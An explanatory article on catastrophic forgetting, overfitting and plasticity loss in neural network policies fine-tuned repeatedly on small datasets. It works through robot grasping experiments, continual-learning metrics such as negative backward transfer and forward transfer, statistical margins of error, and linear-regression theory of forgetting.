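# Catastrophic forgetting and overfitting when neural network policies are fine-tuned repeatedly on small datasets

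## Policies, fine-tuning and what can be lost

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In current machine learning, the rule is nearly always a neural network that takes an observation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. Robot controllers and game players are policies. So are language models, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. People often start with an already trained network, called the base policy, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small dataset for a particular task. When another task comes up, they fine-tune again.

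The best-known failure in fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a policy trained on a new task can no longer do an old one. The policy can also memorise the small dataset without learning the task, or become worse at learning anything further after several rounds of fine-tuning.

The policy for a kitchen robot arm receives a camera image and an instruction such as "open the drawer", and outputs a movement of the gripper. Its output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training the policy requires a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. If a person has steered the arm through the task, the loss can be the average difference between the movement the policy outputs and the one the person made at the same moment. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes.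 A gradient update shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of many thousands of these updates.

Pretraining is the long first run of this procedure, on a large and varied dataset. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and uses far less data. Suppose the arm can already handle mugs and stoves, and the kitchen gets a new cabinet with a stiff drawer. The engineer records 50 demonstrations of somebody opening the drawer and fine-tunes on those. The loss is now an average over those 50 recordings, and no term in it involves mugs, so an update that improves the drawer behaviour but ruins the mug behaviour still lowers the loss. This can easily happen because both behaviours depend on the same weights. How badly the mug behaviour suffers depends on how the gradients of the two tasks align.

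### Kinds of training, and the robots in the experiments

Training a policy to reproduce recorded actions or answers, as in the drawer example, is supervised fine-tuning. Roboticists call it behaviour cloning when the records are demonstrations. The main alternative is reinforcement learning: the policy attempts the task, a reward scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. On-policy reinforcement learning trains only on attempts by the current policy. Off-policy reinforcement learning can also reuse attempts from older versions of the policy or from another controller, which is attractive on a real robot, where every attempt takes time.

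Some methods try to limit the damage by restricting how far the policy's behaviour may drift from the base policy, usually measured by the KL divergence between their action distributions. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it depends on their order. If the base policy splits 50/50 between two actions and the new one splits 90/10, KL(new‖base) is 0.37 and KL(base‖new) is 0.51. The measured drift also depends on which observations are used, since a policy can match its base exactly on drawers and differ greatly on mugs. Another common restriction is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, the correction might be the product of a 1,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,000 one, so 16,000 numbers are trained instead of a million.

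Much of the recent robot evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained policies that take images and a written instruction and output actions. Engineers typically build a VLA from a model pretrained on internet images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two VLAs of about 3 billion weights each with small policies of 15 to 26 million weights.

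The standard test bed is LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations per task. Three of its suites have ten tasks each and vary only one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always puts a bowl on a plate, but the location of the correct bowl changes. In LIBERO-Object the object changes, and in LIBERO-Goal the goal changes while the scene stays fixed. The other 100 tasks mix all of these variations, and ten long ones form a fourth suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

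LIBERO is convenient but probably too easy a test of forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) object that its tasks closely resemble one another and that VLA pretraining data often already includes such benchmarks, so a policy that seems to retain a skill may only be relying on what it memorised in pretraining.

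### Which test finds which loss

An engineer checks for forgetting by rerunning the old tasks, for example by testing whether a robot arm can still pick up a mug after it has been trained on drawers. These tests take time on the robot, and people skip them.

Overfitting shows up as failures on cases of the new task that weren't in the training data. The arm may reproduce all 50 recordings almost perfectly and still miss the handle when the cabinet stands ten centimetres to the left. Researchers can't detect this from the loss on the recordings, because it keeps falling while performance on new drawer positions gets worse.

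Plasticity is the network's ability to improve on a new task within a fixed training budget, and testing it takes a later task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it as the fraction of the loss on a practice problem that the network removes in a set number of updates:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{\text{loss before} - \text{loss after } T \text{ updates}}{\text{loss before}}$$

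If a fresh network gets from 2.0 to 0.5 in the allotted updates, it scores 0.75. If the same network, after ten rounds of fine-tuning, only gets from 2.0 to 1.5 in that many updates, it scores 0.25. The budget is essential because a slow network may eventually reach 0.5. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) also allows the budget to be measured in samples, computation or energy.

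The practice problem is artificial. In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, Lyle and colleagues (2023) proposed a version in which the network has to imitate the scrambled output of a randomly initialised network. Bordne and Biedenkapp instead create targets by adding random offsets to the network's own current outputs, which keeps the starting loss about the same throughout training. Both versions measure how readily the network can change its outputs, which is only indirect evidence of how well it will learn the next drawer task. An older name for much the same difficulty is "intransigence", which *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines as a model's inability to update its knowledge.

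Overfitting and lost plasticity can look identical to someone watching the arm, because it fails at the new task in both cases. Performance on the training data distinguishes them. A policy that fits its 50 recordings but fails on drawers it wasn't trained on has overfitted. If it can't even fit the recordings in the number of updates that used to be enough, lost plasticity is the more likely cause.

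### The arithmetic experiment of 1989

The term "catastrophic interference" goes back to the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who in 1989 taught a small neural network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), describes their experiment. They first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts without showing it the ones again. Within one to five passes of the new training, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by fifteen the network got none of the ones right.

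People's memories also interfere with each other, and researchers had expected some interference in the network, but the speed of its forgetting surprised them. In an earlier experiment, people who learned one set of word pairs and then a conflicting set forgot the first set gradually. French attributes the network's collapse to the same feature that makes networks useful, which is that a single set of shared weights stores everything. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from what it has seen to what it hasn't, but it also means the ones facts have no separate place where new learning can't disturb them.

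French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the stability–plasticity problem, which is how to build a system that responds to new input without being radically disrupted by it. Freezing all the weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents learning. Less drastic remedies can still limit learning to some degree. In *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks for reinforcement learning, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) criticise existing methods for reducing forgetting by suppressing later learning.

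Whether a network has forgotten something depends on how forgetting is measured. McCloskey and Cohen scored the network's answers. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases where it could not. A success rate of zero on an old task therefore shows that the policy no longer does the task, but not how much of the skill remains in the weights.

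### Scoring a sequence of tasks

Suppose the kitchen arm needs to learn the mug, drawer and stove tasks. In single-step fine-tuning, the engineer fine-tunes the base policy separately on each task. A step here is a whole round of fine-tuning, not one gradient update. In sequential fine-tuning, each round starts from the previous round's final weights. The continual-learning penalty is how much worse the policy does on its newest task after sequential fine-tuning than after single-step fine-tuning on that task. Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) made this comparison on a real grasping robot in *Never Stop Learning*, and left the effect on earlier tasks for future work.

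The success rates below are invented. The first three rows show one policy's results through the sequence, and the last row shows the single-step results, each from a separate copy of the base policy.

| | Mug | Drawer | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 (mug) | 90% | – | – |
| After round 2 (drawer) | 30% | 80% | – |
| After round 3 (stove) | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Single-step fine-tuning | 90% | 80% | 85% |

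Average success at the end is (0 + 0 + 85)/3, or about 28%.

Negative backward transfer (NBT) measures the forgetting. In LIBERO's definition, rearranged a little, with $s_k(r)$ for success on task $k$ after round $r$ and $K$ for the number of tasks,

$$\text{NBT}_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1) + \dots + s_k(K)}{K-k}$$

A task's NBT is its success rate right after the policy learned it minus its average success rate over all later stages, which equals the average of the drops. A positive value means forgetting. The mug task was down 60 points after round 2 and 90 points after round 3, so its NBT is 75. The drawer task has only one later stage, with a drop of 80 points, so its NBT is 80. The stove task has no later stages, so the formula would divide by zero, and it is sensible to leave that task out and average the other two. The result is 77.5 points, or 0.775 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

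Some papers report backward transfer (BWT) instead, and flipping the sign does not always convert one measure into the other. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) subtract each task's original score from its final score and average the differences. In the table above, the differences are −90 for the mug and −80 for the drawer, so BWT is −85.

Sequential fine-tuning reached 80% on the drawer and 85% on the stove, the same as single-step fine-tuning, so the penalty is zero for both tasks. The penalty does not reflect the fact that the arm can do only one of the three tasks.

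The opposite failure would occur if the engineer stopped updating the weights after round 1 and the arm never succeeded with drawers or stoves. NBT would be zero, since the mug would stay at 90% and the other two tasks had no earlier success to lose. The penalty would be 80 points on the drawer and 85 on the stove. Average success would be 30%, almost the same as for the policy that forgot everything, which is a good reason not to rely on the average alone.

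The first pattern appears on real robots. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA on five single-arm tasks in sequence and scored it from 0 to 100, with partial credit for half-finished attempts. After all five, it scored 85.0 on the last task, pushing a box, the same as a policy fine-tuned on that task alone. But it scored only 20 and 0 on the first two, stacking bowls and hanging a cup, where single-task policies had scored 100 and 97.5. When tested just after training on each task, it beat the single-task policies by an average of 11.6 points over the second to fifth tasks. Nearly all of that gain must come from towel-folding, where the single-task policy scored only 52, because the cup and button tasks left almost no room to improve.

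Huihan Liu and colleagues report that GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, had an average success of 0.964 and an NBT of 0.752 with plain sequential fine-tuning on LIBERO-Object in simulation. The 0.964 is presumably success measured right after each task, since a policy that had forgotten so much could hardly still average 0.964 at the end.

NBT also makes forgetting look milder in weak policies. A drop in success rate from 90% to zero counts as 0.90, while a drop from 40% to zero counts as 0.40, though both policies have lost the whole skill. Huihan Liu and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each drop by the original success rate, so that complete loss always scores 1.

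The penalty is also a net figure, so it needs careful interpretation. Practice on drawers may help with cupboards, and that help can hide a real decline in plasticity. A penalty of zero could mean that neither effect occurred or that two large effects cancelled out.

### What "forward transfer" means depends on the paper

Many papers report forward transfer, a measure of how earlier learning influences later tasks, but they compute it in ways that are not interchangeable. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as accuracy on a task before any training on it, minus the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses accuracy right after training on the task, minus that of a separate model trained only on that task. Zhu and colleagues do nearly the same with a fine-tuned VLA as the baseline, so their figure is the continual-learning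 penalty with its sign reversed. Wołczyk and colleagues take the area between the sequential and single-task learning curves and divide it by the room left for improvement, so faster learning counts even if both policies end up equally good. A 2025 review, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, lists one definition for robots and a different one for everything else.

LIBERO's measure of forward transfer is the easiest to misread because it subtracts no baseline. Liu and colleagues average the policy's success over eleven checkpoints while it trains on the new task, so a policy could score well on an easy task even if earlier tasks had taught it nothing. They report that sequential fine-tuning generally beats the specialised lifelong-learning methods on this measure, which means those methods interfered with learning the new task. Determining whether the earlier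 tasks helped would require a single-step baseline.

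## Grasping-robot experiments: fine-tuning once, in sequence and for too long

Measuring the continual-learning penalty on a real robot takes a lot of work, because each task requires fine-tuning twice, once in a single step and once as part of a sequence, and all the resulting policies must then be tested. Julian and colleagues did this in 2020 with an arm that picks objects out of a bin. They concluded that fine-tuning in sequence imposes "very little performance penalty". Their results rule out a collapse in performance but are too noisy to show that the penalty is that small. Whether sequential fine-tuning appears to hurt or help even depends on which single-step policy it is compared with.

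### The base policy

The base policy follows a design that Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *QT-Opt*. Its network has about 1.2 million weights, roughly 2,500 times fewer than a 3-billion-weight VLA. It takes the camera image and one candidate movement of the gripper, and outputs a score, Q(s, a), which estimates the reward the attempt will earn if the robot makes movement a in situation s. To choose a movement, the controller samples 64 candidates, keeps the six with the highest scores, samples 64 more from the region around those six, and picks the one with the highest score.

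The reward is 1 if the gripper ends up holding an object above a certain height and 0 if it doesn't, with a small deduction for each movement along the way. Most movements therefore earn nothing by themselves, and training needs some other way to grade them. QT-Opt uses the best score available in the next situation, s′:

$$\text{target for } Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards its target. Slightly older copies of the network compute the score on the right, which keeps training stable. The method is off-policy because the formula doesn't depend on which controller chose the movement.

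Julian and colleagues pretrained the network on 580,000 recorded grasps of 1,000 different objects, then continued training it on 28,000 new grasps that the robot made with the current version of the policy. The finished policy picked up 96% of objects it hadn't seen before. It succeeded 86% of the time on the six harder objects they used for most of the later tests.

### Five altered conditions and one recipe

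Next, the researchers changed the robot or its surroundings, making each change more severe until the policy performed poorly. They glued a black-and-white checkerboard to the floor of the workspace, and the robot began grabbing at the edges of the squares. They shone a halogen lamp across the scene. They fitted a gripper that was 1 cm longer, narrower and stiffer, and in another condition moved the gripper 10 cm to one side. Last, they filled the bin with transparent plastic bottles, which the robot often tried to grasp where two bottles touched. Milder versions of these changes, such as moving the gripper 5 cm, did no harm.

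Every fine-tuning run followed the same recipe. The base policy made up to 800 grasp attempts in the altered condition, at about 100 an hour. Training then restarted from the base policy's weights and ran for 500,000 gradient updates, with the learning rate (the size of each update) at a quarter of its pretraining value. Half of the training examples came from the new grasps and half from the old 608,000, so even with the largest new dataset, each new grasp appeared about 760 times as often as each old one. The robot collected no further data during training.

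Julian and colleagues repeated this with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 new grasps. As a control, they also ran the recipe on new data from the original task. They tested each policy with at least 50 grasps. The whole study took more than 15,000 grasps and 14 days of robot time. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| | Base policy | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
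|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 50 | 67 | 48 | 71 | 47 | 89 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh lighting | 32 | 23 | 16 | 52 | 44 | 58 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
| Longer gripper | 75 | 93 | 67 | 80 | 51 | 90 | 69 | 0 | 14 |
| Offset gripper | 43 | 73 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 91 | 98 | 37 | 47 |
| Transparent bottles | 49 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 65 | 58 | 66 | 27 | 20 |
| Original task | 86 | 98 | 81 | 84 | 78 | 93 | 89 | 0 | 12 |

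Fine-tuning on 800 grasps raised success by 40 percentage points on the checkerboard, 31 under the lamp, 55 with the offset gripper and 17 on the bottles. These are large gains for eight hours of data collection, which added less than 0.2% to the policy's earlier training data. With the longer gripper, though, success fell from 75% to 69%.

Below 400 grasps, success rates vary erratically with the amount of data. Doubling the data from 25 to 50 grasps lowered success on all six tasks, and going from 100 to 200 lowered it on five of them, by 29 points for the longer gripper. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the fixed training length, since 500,000 updates may be too many for a small dataset. That may be part of the cause, but if it were the only one, the smallest datasets should have given the worst results, and the 25-grasp policies beat the 200-grasp ones on four of the six tasks.

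The control row indicates roughly how much of this is noise. The policy had already trained on more than 600,000 attempts at the original task, so a few more grasps should have changed little, yet success ranged from 78% to 98%. Julian and colleagues list the 98%, which came from 25 extra grasps, as a 12-point improvement on the base policy, but luck seems a likelier explanation.

### Starting without the grasping weights

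The last two columns show the results of applying the recipe, with 800 new grasps, to networks that had never learned to grasp. One started from random weights, and the other took its image-processing layers from a network trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neither scored above 47%, and both scored zero on the checkerboard.

Pretraining on grasping clearly helped a lot, but these failures don't establish that 800 grasps are too few to learn from. If the recipe was identical, both networks drew half of their examples from the 608,000 old grasps, and they still scored 0% and 12% on the original task. Their training may have stopped too early. Kalashnikov and colleagues needed up to 15 million updates to train such a network, thirty times as many as these two had.

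Julian and colleagues first tried keeping the ImageNet layers frozen, but that policy never succeeded. They also compared the grasping network's weights before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the gripper moved sideways had substantially changed the layers that process images, although the objects and lighting were the same. They attribute this to hand-eye coordination, because the gripper now appears in a different part of the camera image. Freezing those layers to protect old skills would therefore probably have hindered learning the new one.

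Replacing the network's final layers also hurt performance. In simulation, a policy trained to grasp opaque blocks was then fine-tuned to grasp semi-transparent ones, collecting new data as it trained. After 5,000 new grasps, a policy that started with all the pretrained weights had returned to the original success rate of 98%, while one with freshly initialised final layers had barely reached 30%.

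### Five rounds in a row

In the sequential experiment, Julian and colleagues fine-tuned one policy on harsh lighting, transparent bottles, the checkerboard, the longer gripper and the offset gripper, in that order, with 800 grasps for each. They scored the policy on each new condition and subtracted the best score that single-step fine-tuning had reached on that condition with any dataset size. The first round is itself single-step fine-tuning, so the comparison covers only the other four rounds.

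In the table below, success rates are in percent and differences are in percentage points. A negative difference means sequential fine-tuning did worse. The last two columns repeat the comparison using only single-step policies that also had 800 grasps.

| Condition, in order | Sequential | Best single-step | Difference | Single-step with 800 grasps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh lighting | 63 | 63 | – | 63 | – |
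| Transparent bottles | 74 | 66 | +8 ± 18 | 66 | +8 ± 18 |
| Checkerboard | 86 | 90 | −4 ± 13 | 90 | −4 ± 13 |
| Longer gripper | 88 | 93 | −5 ± 11 | 69 | +19 ± 16 |
| Offset gripper | 91 | 98 | −7 ± 9 | 98 | −7 ± 9 |
| Average of the last four | 85 | 87 | −2 ± 7 | 81 | +4 ± 7 |

Julian and colleagues describe the differences as within their margin of error, but give no figure for that margin. The ± values come from the standard formula for a 95% margin on the difference between two success rates, assuming 50 test grasps for each policy:

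$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{50}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{50}}$$

For the bottles, $p_1$ is 0.74 and $p_2$ is 0.66, which gives a margin of ±18 percentage points. Fifty grasps can't produce an odd percentage such as 91%, so some policies must have had more than 50 test grasps, and the real margins may be slightly narrower.

The differences against the best single-step policy are indeed all smaller than their margins. Julian and colleagues infer from this that the effect of sequential fine-tuning is very small, and that doesn't follow. A result inside the margin of error is compatible with no penalty, but also with any penalty that the margin allows. For the offset gripper, that could be 16 points. (Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for rates near 100%, makes it 18.)

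Detecting a small penalty would have taken far more testing. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. The same calculation gives almost 700 for 85% against 90%, which is closer to the rates here. Even measuring a single success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real attempts, according to the 2026 review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*.

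Pooling the four conditions gives a narrower range, with an average difference of −2 ± 7 points from the best single-step policies. The average penalty was therefore probably below 9 points, accounting only for chance variation in the test grasps.

### Which single-step policy to compare with

The best single-step score came from the 800-grasp dataset on every altered condition except the longer gripper, where the best score, 93%, came after only 25 grasps. The sequential policy had 800 grasps with the longer gripper, and the single-step policy with the same data scored 69%. Comparing the two at matched data therefore changes the sequential policy's result on the longer gripper from 5 points worse to 19 points better, and its average from 2 points worse to 4 points better.

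Taking the best score also puts sequential fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because it had only one try at each condition. If six equally good policies differ only by chance, the highest of their scores will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above their true success rate. The six scores in the control row have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so the best of six would be nearly ten points too high. The single-step scores for the altered conditions aren't repeated tries at the same thing, since some policies had far more data, but the scores for the longer gripper show no clear relation to the amount of data.

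The +19 doesn't prove that earlier rounds helped. It barely exceeds its margin, and with four comparisons, one will fairly often do that by chance. The single-step policy also did unusually badly, worse than the base policy without any fine-tuning.

With matched data, the differences between the sequentially fine-tuned policies and the single-step policies are +8, −4, +19 and −7, which show no steady decline. The differences from the best single-step policies do fall with every round, from +8 to −4, −5 and −7. Julian and colleagues ran the tasks in only one order, so nobody can separate the effect of being fifth in the sequence from the effect of the offset gripper. Five orders, with each condition appearing once in each position, would have been enough to start separating them.

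All these margins leave out variation between training runs. Two runs with the same data can produce policies of different quality, and testing one policy more often does not reduce this variation. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which used 50 real attempts per task and policy in each condition, states that its confidence intervals leave out this variation and that it may have missed small effects.

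The control row suggests the omission matters here. At that success rate, chance in 50 test grasps should give a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, but the observed value is 7.6. If the standard deviation is 7.6 for every policy, the margin on a single comparison grows to about ±21 points, which is larger than the +19 difference, and the margin on the average grows to about ±11. This estimate is rough because it rests on six policies with different amounts of data and treats the rounds of the sequence as independent. But it does not rule out an average penalty of 13 points against the best single-step policies, or 7 points at matched data.

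The sequence does show that the policy could still learn after four rounds of fine-tuning. In the fifth round, it reached 91% success with the offset gripper, compared with less than 50% for the base policy. A severe loss of plasticity would have been obvious even with 50 test grasps.

### What the replayed data may have hidden

Each round of the sequence drew half of its examples from the original 608,000 grasps. Because the policy kept training on general grasping, the experiment doesn't show what five rounds on new data alone would have done. Replay can also slow learning; in Julian and colleagues' simulations, policies learned the new task faster when a larger share of the training examples came from it.

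The sequence also had an unrealistic advantage in its new data, because it reused the 800-grasp datasets that the base policy had collected for the single-step experiment. Using the same data in both experiments makes the starting weights easier to compare, but a robot that really went through five changes would collect each dataset with its latest policy. If one round left it worse at exploring, the next round would have poorer data to learn from. The changes also didn't accumulate, so the robot never had to pick up transparent bottles under the halogen lamp.

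The later training rounds included no grasps from the earlier altered conditions. If the policy forgot anything, it most likely forgot the skills it had just learned, such as coping with the lamp, but nobody retested those.

In the conference version of their study, but not in the July 2020 preprint, Julian and colleagues claim that the sequentially fine-tuned policies had not forgotten the base task. They give no real-robot success rates to support this. Their published evidence is a simulation, repeated ten times, in which a policy learned to grasp opaque objects from 3,500 attempts and then transparent ones from 75. The policy kept its success rate on opaque objects throughout 500,000 updates and reached the same rate on transparent objects after about 200,000.

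They compared their recipe with a progressive neural network, which leaves the old network untouched and trains a second one that can use its features. This guarantees that the old skill is preserved, but with only 75 attempts to learn from, the second network never got above 10% success on transparent objects. Julian and colleagues' simple recipe reached 50%, apparently without any forgetting, at least with one new task and plenty of old data in the training mix.

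### Training for too long

Fine-tuning stopped after 500,000 updates for all these policies. Julian and colleagues chose that number after longer trial runs in which they tested the robot at intervals. They published one of these runs, for the offset gripper with 400 new grasps. The success rate rose quickly until around 500,000 updates, then dropped sharply and never recovered. It ended below the base policy's success rate, which was 43% in one test of this condition and 47% in another.

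Each point on that curve seems to rest on only about ten grasps, so the curve's exact shape means little. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives the margin for ten trials as about ±30 points near a 50% success rate and ±19 near 90%. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 17% to 69%, according to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training. It is therefore uncertain whether the over-trained policy was worse than the base policy. The fall in success rate is much harder to dismiss, because a policy with the same 400 grasps and 500,000 updates scored 91% over at least 50 tests in the main study.

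The decline can't be due to the number of updates alone. If every round of the sequence also ran for 500,000 updates, as the recipe implies, the sequential policy was still at 91% after 2.5 million. It trained on a new dataset of 800 grasps each round, whereas the over-trained policy used the same 400 throughout. That fits Julian and colleagues' diagnosis that the over-trained policy overfitted to those grasps and overwrote what it had learned in pretraining. They don't report how well it fitted the 400 grasps, so other faults of off-policy training remain possible.

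Julian and colleagues title the graph "Forgetting in Off-Policy Fine-Tuning", but it shows success only on the new task. The over-trained policy's performance on ordinary grasping, with the gripper back in its usual place, is unknown.

They also write that this kind of overfitting damages a network's ability to adapt to new tasks later, but they did not measure that. To test it, they would have had to fine-tune both the over-trained policy and the policy at 500,000 updates on the same new data. The sequential experiment can't replace this test, because they stopped training every policy in it before the damage began, as far as they could tell.

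## How training on new data changes behaviour on old tasks

Interference is the effect that training on one task, such as opening drawers, has on another, such as handling mugs. It can improve or harm the old skill, and for small updates we can use basic calculus to predict which will happen.

### One update, then many

Write $g_\text{old}$ for the gradient of the mug loss and $g_\text{new}$ for the gradient of the drawer loss. An update on the drawer data moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_\text{new}$, where η is the learning rate. If the move is small enough, the mug loss changes by its own gradient times the move:

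$$\Delta L_\text{old} \approx -\eta\; g_\text{old}\cdot g_\text{new}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. For gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1), the dot product is 5, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the drawer update lowers the mug loss by about 0.05. For (3, 1) and (−2, 1), it is −5, so the update raises the mug loss by about the same amount.

If the policy has just finished training on mugs, though, it is probably near a minimum of the mug loss, where $g_\text{old}$ is close to zero. The formula then predicts no change at all, whatever the drawer data. The damage appears only in the next term of the expansion:

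$$\Delta L_\text{old} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H\, d$$

Here d is the total displacement of the weights from the minimum, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction. Doubling d quadruples the increase in the old loss, while moving in a direction where that loss is flat doesn't increase it.

Suppose ten updates each move the weights by the same small amount in the same direction. If the damage after one update is 1 unit, the damage after ten is 100, and the tenth update alone adds 19. The first update does little damage because the policy starts at a minimum of the old-task loss, but each later update in that direction does more because the loss gets steeper. In terms of the first formula, $g_\text{old}$ has grown from zero to $Hd$, and its dot product with $g_\text{new}$ is now negative. If the ten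 updates had unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the average damage would be about 10 units. Fifty recordings of one drawer probably produce gradients that largely agree, so the damage from a small, repetitive dataset is likely to be closer to 100 units than to 10.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that the base policy outputs probabilities that already match the old task perfectly. The damage is then the KL divergence KL(base‖new), averaged over the old task's inputs. For a small displacement $d$, this is about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$, where the curvature $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits how far important weights move, uses the same approximation.

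### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a policy with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the loss is half the squared error. The old task has one input, (1, 1), with target 2, and weights of (1, 1) fit it exactly. The new task has the input (1, 0), also with target 2, but the policy predicts 1 with the old weights.

The new task's gradient is the prediction error times the input, or (−1, 0), so training changes only the first weight. The weights end at (2, 1), where the prediction on the new task is correct but the prediction on the old task has risen from 2 to 3. Because the loss is quadratic, the second-order formula gives the increase in the old task's loss exactly. Every entry of H is 1 and the weights moved by (1, 0), so the loss rises by ½, which is half the square of the error now made on the old task.

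If the new input were (1, −1) instead, with the same target, training would move the weights along (1, −1) to (2, 0). The old prediction would still be 2 + 0 = 2. Nothing would be forgotten, because the two inputs are perpendicular and moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the old loss.

If the policy goes back and forth between the first two tasks, training on each one until it fits, the results are as follows.

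| Just trained on | Weights | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| New | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Old | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| New | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Old | (1.75, 0.25) | 0 | 0.25 |
| New | (2, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |

The error on the old task after each return to the new task falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the weights approach (2, 0), which solves both tasks. Training on both tasks at once would have reached a solution to both directly.

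### What the linear theory proves

The example is a small case of the theory in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies linear models with more weights than they need, so that many settings of the weights fit any one task perfectly. Gradient descent on a task ends at the setting nearest to where it started. In the example, the old task's solutions form the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and the new task's solutions form the line $w_1 = 2$. Each round of training moves the weights from one line to the nearest point on the other. Because the lines meet at 45°, each round multiplies the distance to the meeting point by cos 45°, about 0.71, so two rounds halve it.

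Evron and colleagues prove that learning a second task leaves the first intact, regardless of the targets, only if every angle between the two tasks' sets of inputs is 0° or 90°. Tasks at 90° don't interfere because they use separate directions in weight space, while tasks at 0° use the same directions. Evron and colleagues assume that some weights solve both tasks, so at 0° a policy that fits one already fits the other. A single pass through the two tasks can cause the most forgetting at an angle of 45°.

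Repeated training changes which pairs of tasks have the most forgetting. When the angle between two tasks is 10°, one pass can cause at most about 12% of the forgetting it can cause at 45°. But each further cycle removes only 3% of the error, compared with half at 45°, because the two lines are so close together that each perpendicular is very short. After many cycles, the most forgetting therefore remains between nearly identical tasks.

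Forgetting can be almost total when a model trains on a long list of tasks once each. Evron and colleagues construct a list where this happens by making each task similar to the one before, so that the weights never get much closer to a solution that fits all the tasks, and choosing a last task that undoes most of the earlier learning. If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order, even worst-case forgetting shrinks towards zero.

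These guarantees hold only if one set of weights solves every task, training converges on each task, and the model is linear, so the curvature is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradients and the curvature both change as the weights change.

### Where the formulas stop working

In large language models, the first-order formula predicts the effects of small weight changes very accurately, but it predicts the effects of a whole fine-tuning run poorly. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA. For each of 64 facts, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. The model has forgotten a fact when this margin drops below zero. They made small changes to the weights in a few directions, measured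 how the margins changed, and used the measurements to predict the effects of other small changes. Predicted and actual changes in the margins had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

Yet five preregistered predictions of forgetting that Su and Zhang based on these measurements failed on new data. In the smallest model, losing a single fact takes a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. They had more success with the less ambitious aim of putting an upper limit on the chance that a fact's margin gets close to zero. A limit that treated each fact's sensitivity as constant failed in 14 of 112 conditions. Every failure involved a fact whose sensitivity changed so much during training that the change alone could use up its margin. A limit that allowed for this change held in all 112 conditions, but it provides no assurance about such facts.

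The direction of training can also change, which Springer and colleagues argue makes an apparently harmless dataset dangerous. In a simple example, the old loss is ½b², the new loss is −a(1 + b), and the weights a and b both start at zero. The first update changes only a, so the old task looks safe. But the slope of the new loss in b is −a, so training starts to move b once a has grown. After a short training time t, a is about t, b is about t²/2 and the old loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the old loss by about 16.

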